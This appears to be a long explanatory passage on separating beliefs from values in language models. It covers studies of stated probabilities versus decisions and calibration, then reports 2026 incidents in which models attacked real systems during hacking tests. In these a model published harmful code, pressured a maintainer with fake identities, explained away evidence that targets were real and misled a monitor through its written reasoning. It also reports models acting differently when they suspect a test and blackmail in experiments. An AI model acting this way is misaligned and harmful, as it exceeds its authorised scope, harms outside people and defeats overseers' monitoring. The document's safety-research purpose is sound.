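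Yamin and colleagues prove that a stated belief meets both conditions exactly when some approximately rational agent could hold that belief and make the same decisions. They tested four models on structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task. The models could diagnose, clear or defer.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with clear monotonicity |
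|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. Most failures were small, though. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated monotonicity, and six others were inconclusive.

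A model can fail the sufficiency test even if its stated probability and its decision come from the same belief. When experimenters ask for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically differ by about 0.1. If the stated probability is a noisy reading of the belief, the decision is a second noisy reading, and the two together predict the truth better than the stated probability alone.

### Inferring a model's costs

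Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, next used the stated probabilities to work out what the same models' decisions implied about their values. They assigned one cost to a false alarm, one to a miss and one to deferring, and assumed that a model chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(−L(a)) / Σ_b exp(−L(b))

Here L(a) is the expected cost of a at the stated probability, and the sum runs over all three actions. Suppose the costs are 2 for a false alarm, 8 for a miss and 1 for deferring, and the stated probability is 0.3. Diagnosing has an expected cost of 1.4, clearing 2.4 and deferring 1. The model should diagnose about 35% of the time, clear 13% and defer 52%. The researchers worked backwards, looking for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

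The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its probabilities and each set of costs. For the last two columns, they included a probability in the request for a decision and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, given its own stated probability | Fitted costs, given the true probability |
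|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% |

The stated costs described the decisions poorly and often exaggerated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. An inspector who asked a model about its values would therefore have got a misleading answer. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some high scores also reveal little, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero reproduces that behaviour whatever the model believes.

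### Changing one component with a prompt

Yamin and colleagues then tried to change the models' costs by stating new ones in the prompt. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close to the stated costs.

To test whether the instruction changed only the costs, the researchers predicted how much it would reduce the total cost of the model's errors if the model's beliefs stayed the same. Across models, tasks and cost settings, the predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. When the researchers replaced the instructed costs with those implied by the model's new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91.

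Suppose a model acts as though a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a user tells it to treat a miss as nine times as bad. Leaving deferral aside, its threshold for diagnosis should fall from 33% to 10%. If the model adopts a ratio of only 4, the threshold falls to 20%, and it still clears a patient whose risk is 15%. The instruction has changed the model's values too little, and has not changed its beliefs. The correlation of 0.91 supports this account, although some agreement is inevitable because the researchers fitted the adopted ratios to the same decisions they used the ratios to predict.

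Stating the costs had some effect on beliefs. When the researchers included costs in the request for a probability, the answers typically differed from the originals by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when they repeated the original request. The change was small for GPT-5 with high reasoning and largest for Llama.

Changing beliefs was less straightforward. The researchers gave the models the true probability of disease and predicted the benefit, assuming the models' costs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 when the prediction also allowed the costs to change. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly.

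The models also became more decisive when given their own earlier estimates, so new information cannot be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a prompt aimed at beliefs can also change the effective preferences. Alternatively, the models may have deferred because they were unsure of the probability, and a definite number removed that doubt. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the fitted costs, because the formula includes the probability but not how sure the model is of it.

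Even the wording of a probability can change a model's advice. A doctor can describe the same operation as having a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 medical, financial, legal and career scenarios with paired descriptions of this kind. The category of advice changed in 32.4% of complete groups of prompts, although few changes were direct reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form greatly reduced the effect.

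### General preferences

The fitted costs apply to one medical task at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that apply more widely. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical method treats each utility as varying randomly around an average, so a language model that slightly prefers one outcome will sometimes choose the other.

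Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as these models get larger. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

These utilities depend on the model's beliefs. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, and each state is only implied by a short description. For example, how much the model values AI systems owning property depends on what it expects to happen as a result. If retraining changes a model's answer, the model may value the same consequences differently or expect different ones.

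### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a latent variable, a number between 0 and 1. They infer it from many answers instead of assuming that any single answer states it, and test whether it predicts the model's other answers.

They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 responses. Three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions. Twelve of the decisions presented four thresholds in three equivalent ways. For example, these instructions all call for action when the probability is above 10%:

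- Act if the probability is at least 10%.
- Accept a bet that gains 9 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not.
- Treat a miss as 9 times as costly as a false alarm.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability judgements predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. When two cases had different responses, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two latent numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

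In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Smolin and Wilder also used a different measure from Yamin and colleagues to check whether the inferred belief was sufficient, meaning that the decisions add no information about the truth once that belief is known. In highly capable models the decisions added little, with average violations below 5%.

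The three kinds of instruction also test whether a user can change a model's values while its belief stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate, acted once its belief reached a level close to the instructed threshold under all three wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, so the wording affected their apparent values.

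These results support separation more than the study of fitted costs does, partly because the strongest models are newer. The tasks also differ, since Smolin and Wilder's models had to choose one of two actions, whereas much of the change in costs that Yamin and colleagues found involved deferral. Smolin and Wilder also did not test whether the model's thresholds stay the same when it is given a new probability.

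A model's belief about a case can vary from one round of reasoning to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each round. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between rounds. Two copies of a model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence, so the best way to explain a decision is to ask the copy that made it.

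### When the right answer is known

A model that chooses badly may have the wrong probability or have failed to apply the costs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two errors separately by fixing both the costs and the correct probability.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.4, a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a miss has a loss of 7. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if the model acts and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 if it doesn't, so it should act. Belief loss is the extra expected loss, compared with the best action, of the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were true. The optimisation residual is how much higher or lower the expected loss is for the action the model actually takes than for the one that fits its stated probability.

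| Stated probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do not act | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Do not act | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Act | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes the correct decision even though the probability it states supports the opposite one. It may have based its decision on a different belief from the one it stated.

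Sun and colleagues gave models past records with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. On the simplest versions, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and three other leading models with high reasoning made no costly errors. As the number of features grew, these models made some errors, mostly because they got the probabilities wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning mainly failed to apply the costs. Even when given the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

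The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these records, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities but had much less effect on the decisions it made in a separate conversation. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its decisions but barely changed its stated probabilities. The decision training helped much less when the model had to state a probability before deciding.

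Engineers can train a language model's ability to state probabilities separately from its ability to make decisions, but this doesn't give them the separation they want between beliefs and preferences. In an agent built from one file of beliefs and another of preferences, correcting the beliefs should improve every decision that uses them. If training changes a model's stated probabilities but not its decisions, then its decisions don't depend on those stated probabilities.

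Sun and colleagues suggest that decision training may teach a shortcut that bypasses beliefs. However, the improvements carried over to costs absent from training and to a version of the clinical task in which the model could defer. A fixed link between symptoms and actions would not produce this. The model may have learned to estimate the probability better without the improvement showing in the numbers it stated.

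Training on both tasks improved both answers, whether or not the tasks were in the same conversation. Training the model to follow its own stated probability worked best when that probability was still in its context.

### Does training on preferences distort beliefs?

Developers usually train a language model on people's preferences after it has learned to predict text. The calibration plots in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 are early evidence that this later training can make a model's probabilities less reliable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

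In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of models by asking each one the same question many times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, but models further trained with reinforcement learning were not.

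They attribute this to text prediction, which rewards calibrated probabilities. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss, so training tends to correct the error. This works only if the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach. Long reasoning makes that harder, and in their experiments it also worsened calibration.

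Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers a poor measure of its beliefs. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A model trained to predict text does best by producing A 60% of the time, but a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, does best by always producing A. An observer who measures the second model's confidence by repeated sampling will find 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. The model could still represent the 60% internally while choosing the answer with the highest expected reward, so this kind of poor calibration does not prove that its beliefs have changed.

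*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured a similar change during training. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but it also became more overconfident.

The confidence models state in words has problems too. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that it clusters on the same few values for correct and incorrect answers, even after training meant to improve calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes the problems partly to scoring rules that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The paper also cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.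 The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so this difference is harder to explain as a change in what the outputs mean.

Developers can repair much of the damage to calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) started with a model trained directly on people's preferences between answers, which had a calibration error of 0.195. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot teach the model anything about particular questions. The error it removed must therefore have come from how the model expressed its confidence. The further training may have taught the model something new.

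Another remedy is to reward calibration from the start. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that asks the model for an answer and a confidence q, and rewards both correctness and calibration. If the penalty is the squared error in q, as in the scheme for paying the surgeon, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 60%. The model can then choose the most likely answer and still report its uncertainty.

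### Outputs and internal mechanisms

A model could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests while misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and multiplies its internal odds by 19 whenever it states a probability. Its reports still contain all the information in its internal estimates and rise and fall with them, so it passes both tests. As with the two warehouse alarms, an analyst who used the model's reports and decisions to infer how it weighs the two errors would conclude that it considers them equally bad.

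Comparing the reports with actual outcomes would show that they were too high, but not whether the model was mistaken or misreporting. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out deliberate deception. They found that random errors in the reports would have little effect on the fitted costs, but a constant exaggeration could still distort them because it would not cancel out as random errors tend to.

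Smolin and Wilder's latent belief has a similar limitation. It is a number in the observer's statistical model, and the fact that it predicts answers does not show that the network stores such a number or uses it to decide. They note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the language models have beliefs.

Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's internal activity. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes need labelled examples, so a successful probe may reflect information from the labels instead of the model's own belief. A stronger test would change the internal quantity that appears to represent a probability. If that quantity is the model's belief, the model's decisions should shift to match the new probability under every set of penalties for errors, while the threshold at which it acts under each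 set stays the same.

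## When an AI system does harm, was it mistaken about the world or wrong in its values?

In 2026, several language models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Their developers and testers then had to work out why. A model that attacked because it believed the systems were simulated may only need better information, but that would not help if the model knew they were real or did not care whether they were.

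### The incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving the company's Claude language models. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it could attack, but a set-up error had left the internet connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

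| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public library and entered a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered user data at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
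| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

When Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, it attributed them mainly to operational failures and to a false belief, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models might have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep that belief. It added that the false statement about internet access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

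On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Biased reasoning is a fault in how a model forms beliefs, while recklessness is a fault in its values.

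### Four explanations

A model may attack a real system while writing that the system is simulated. At least four explanations could account for this, and they predict different results when researchers change the evidence.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| False belief: the model would stop if it knew the truth | Attacks become rarer as the model comes to think the target is real |
| Belief bent by the goal: the model favours conclusions that let it continue | The model reads the same evidence differently when it has no task to finish |
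| Indifference: the model does not care whether the target is real | Even proof that the target is real makes no difference |
| Momentum: the model continues because of its own earlier steps | A warning loses its effect as the model takes more steps |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic's researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's own reasoning described about 1% as signs of a real system and 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

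The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fresh copies had not read the instructions. A model told that it has no internet access has good reason to start out confident that what it sees is simulated. Suppose it starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic output is three times as likely to come from a real system. Seven independent outputs would then make a real system more likely than a simulation. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, but they were not independent, because a good simulation would make all of them look realistic.

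A strong starting belief can explain why a model changes its mind slowly, but not why Mythos 5 changed its mind in the wrong direction. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That figure had fallen to nearly zero by the time the model published the software, even though it had seen more evidence of a real network by then. The figure rose to about 40% after the model's working record was condensed into a summary, a routine step in long tasks. Condensing the record adds no evidence about the network, so the model's answers must have depended on something else.

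### Small probabilities of serious harm

Even a small chance that its target was real could give Mythos 5 a reason to stop. When the researchers asked at one point how likely that was, it answered 5%. At that probability, by the threshold formula, continuing is better only if attacking a real company is less than 19 times as bad as abandoning a harmless exercise.

The researchers then asked why the model was continuing despite that 5% chance. Its reply described the 5% figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. At 1%, the model ought to stop only if an attack would be more than 99 times as bad as giving up. The question contained no new information about the target, so the model had adjusted its probability to fit its plan.

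When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Its choice of action seems to have influenced its estimate of the probability of harm, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would use that estimate to choose its action.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident and, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

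If the model had acted only when it did not write that the target might be real, the 45% of replays in which it acted would have been about half of the 89% without such a statement. The added signs would then have cut the 45% to about 6%. The simple false-belief explanation therefore fits the actual result poorly. It could be right only if the model still privately thought a real target very unlikely when it wrote that the target might be real.

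The researchers then added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 never continued with its original route after that, whereas a completely indifferent model would have. In 22% of replays, though, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Two explanations still fit both results. Mythos 5 may have distorted its beliefs by explaining away any sign that left room for doubt, or it may have cared so little about the harm that only near-certainty would stop it. As with the two warehouse alarms, we can't tell which is right from its choices alone.

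### Momentum

In another set of replays, the researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still true three turns later and the harm was just as bad, so fixed beliefs and fixed values would not produce this decline. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also contributed to the model's biased interpretation of new evidence, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

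Momentum is also a problem for the replays. Most of them start partway through a record that already contains the model's questionable actions, so the model may continue partly because of what it has just read. In the longer replays, another Claude model invents the outside systems' responses, which may not be realistic. Language models also graded most of the results. A grading error is likely to affect both versions of a replay, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between two versions than in the rate for any one version.

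### Self-reports and internal signals

A model's account of its beliefs depends partly on who it thinks will read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although this kind of evidence misled the company in July.

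A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning claimed that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

The researchers looked for beliefs that the model had not written down, using a tool that turns a network's internal activity into a short text description. They examined 234 actions for which the model had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19%), the description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions where the model was calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

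Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the first tool can invent things and the second only scores single words. Some descriptions also have an innocent interpretation. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which could just refer to the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

### A model that stopped

The internal research model checked more carefully than Mythos 5 did. It used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to test whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

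Much later the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When researchers replayed the ending, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, which casts doubt on the apparent explanation that it stopped because it had corrected a false belief. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

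The model's belief about whether the situation was real did affect its behavior. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. It always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is close to the test of changing an internal belief and watching the decision, but the researchers changed the model's written reasoning, not its internal activity.

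The model's tendency to keep pursuing the task also mattered. In one set of replays, the instructions allowed it to end the exercise without penalty if a fault made the task impossible, and it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. In another set, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the network was real. It left the real targets alone but always started looking for simulated ones. A model that keeps looking for simulated targets to attack will sometimes mistake a real one for a simulated one.

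### A model that knew its target was real

Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was a real operating company, which Mythos 5 got wrong. When the researchers asked, Opus 4.7 said so 89% of the time. But it also claimed to be authorised 75% of the time, mainly because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
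|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but further evidence that the target was real made none, because the model already believed it was. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 fits the false-belief explanation best, but its false belief was about permission.

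This does not show that its values were sound. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. At that probability, continuing is the better choice only if attacking an unrelated company is less than three times as bad as stopping. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

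How hard an agent tries to check a belief depends on how bad it thinks a mistake would be. So if an agent could easily have asked a question and didn't, its false belief may be evidence of what it values, even if it held that belief honestly. Mythos 5 likewise never systematically tested whether its network was real, and Anthropic calls this omission negligent.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

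The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in its tests that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so the model had not been misled about having it. In some runs, though, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds.

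AISI's first report left open what the model had believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) returned to the question with simulated replays. The model's original summary of its work had called real people "personas", and that label carried over into the next stage of the task. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

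With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

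Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Random mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had little information about the training to check this.

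Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered it about as serious as the earlier Mythos 5 incident, although the model had tried permitted methods first. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

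### When a model thinks it is being tested

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of these incidents. The table shows how often models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in AISI's 100 scenarios, and how often they took at least one severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulations.

| Model | AISI's scenarios | Anthropic's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
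| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and because the model running its scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of AISI's scenarios that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models might have no better values than Mythos 5 and differ only in their beliefs about the situation.

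A model that suspects its targets are fake may attack because it expects no harm, while a model that suspects someone is judging its conduct may hold back. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test. In the 2026 simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only when they stated that the environment was fake.

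The models correctly believed that their targets were simulated, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret, because a model with good values might also attack in that situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the extreme case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues put its rate of attempted delivery at 32%, but in 89% of runs it also stated that its tools' responses were fabricated.

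Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real. Models sometimes think the same thing when doing real work, and OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real could therefore do real harm if it mistakes them for a simulation.

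### Training and biased reasoning

Anthropic looked for the source of the bias in Mythos 5's training and found no single cause. Many of the training tasks use mock websites, where the model is correct if it concludes that it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest actions, such as guessing passwords when a task had no intended solution. This behaviour became rarer during training, so the training did not clearly reward it.

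Anthropic found that training on a wider range of alignment tasks reduced the bias. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with the wider range of tasks. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy with the extra tasks 2.8.

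The experiment used only 12 test scenarios, and a language model assigned the scores. But the result is what one would expect if the model's goal was distorting its belief about the network. Learning to accept failure gives a model less reason to conclude that the network is fake, but does not teach it how to recognise a real one.

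## Which designs for safe AI depend on the separation?

Several proposals for safe AI separate what a system predicts from what people want it to do. The table shows where four of them make that separation.

| Design | Beliefs | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A predictor without goals | A definition of harm and a limit on risk |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A model of the world | A safety specification |
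| LeCun's architecture | A learned world model | A fixed cost module |
| Assistance games | Probabilities about the world and about what a person wants | An instruction to serve that person |

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. Neither part is meant to have a goal. In the paper, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but a classifier that gives one class twice the weight does. The fire alarm with thinned training data would therefore have a goal built into its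 beliefs.

The predictor can serve as a guardrail for another AI system that does have goals. When that system proposes an action, the guardrail works in three steps:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule that people have written.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

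Suppose the rule forbids destroying customer data, and an agent wants to delete some old logs. The chance of a violation is 0.1% if the logs do not count as customer data and 60% if they do. As long as the second interpretation is plausible, the guardrail blocks the deletion at any threshold below 60%. People write the rule and set the threshold, but the predictor infers what the rule might mean, so part of the definition of harm depends on the predictor's beliefs.

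### Cautious predictions

An average over theories can hide a serious risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right and could be outvoted. Their cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if the risk of harm exceeds the threshold under any remaining theory.

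| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 50% |

If the threshold is 10%, a guardrail that uses the average risk, 7.1%, allows this action. The cautious guardrail also allows it if α is 0.2, because it drops theory C. If α is 0.05, it keeps theory C and rejects the action, even though the evidence is the same. The set of theories that the guardrail keeps therefore reflects caution as well as belief, like the set of probabilities in maxmin expected utility.

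The paper proves that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the predictor's starting probability for that theory. The guarantee therefore requires that starting probability to be above zero. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten levers on a simulated gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the machine, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little, but when α was close to 1, explosions were common.

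A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. According to the paper, a 10% risk of an explosion on each of 25 turns gives a 93% risk of an explosion overall.

### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two limits on how much the log-odds of a harmful event H may rise compared with giving no answer, one for each answer and one for the whole deployment. If the limit for an answer is log 2, for example, the guardrail withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of H.

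This differs from the decision threshold in expected utility theory, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. With a limit of log 2, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 to 3 in a million but allows one that raises it from 10% to 18%, although the second adds 40,000 times as much risk. (The rule also treats all probabilities below a chosen floor as equal, so a high enough floor would let the first answer through.) Designers can't choose the limit from the harm and the benefit alone, because its effect also depends on the background risk.

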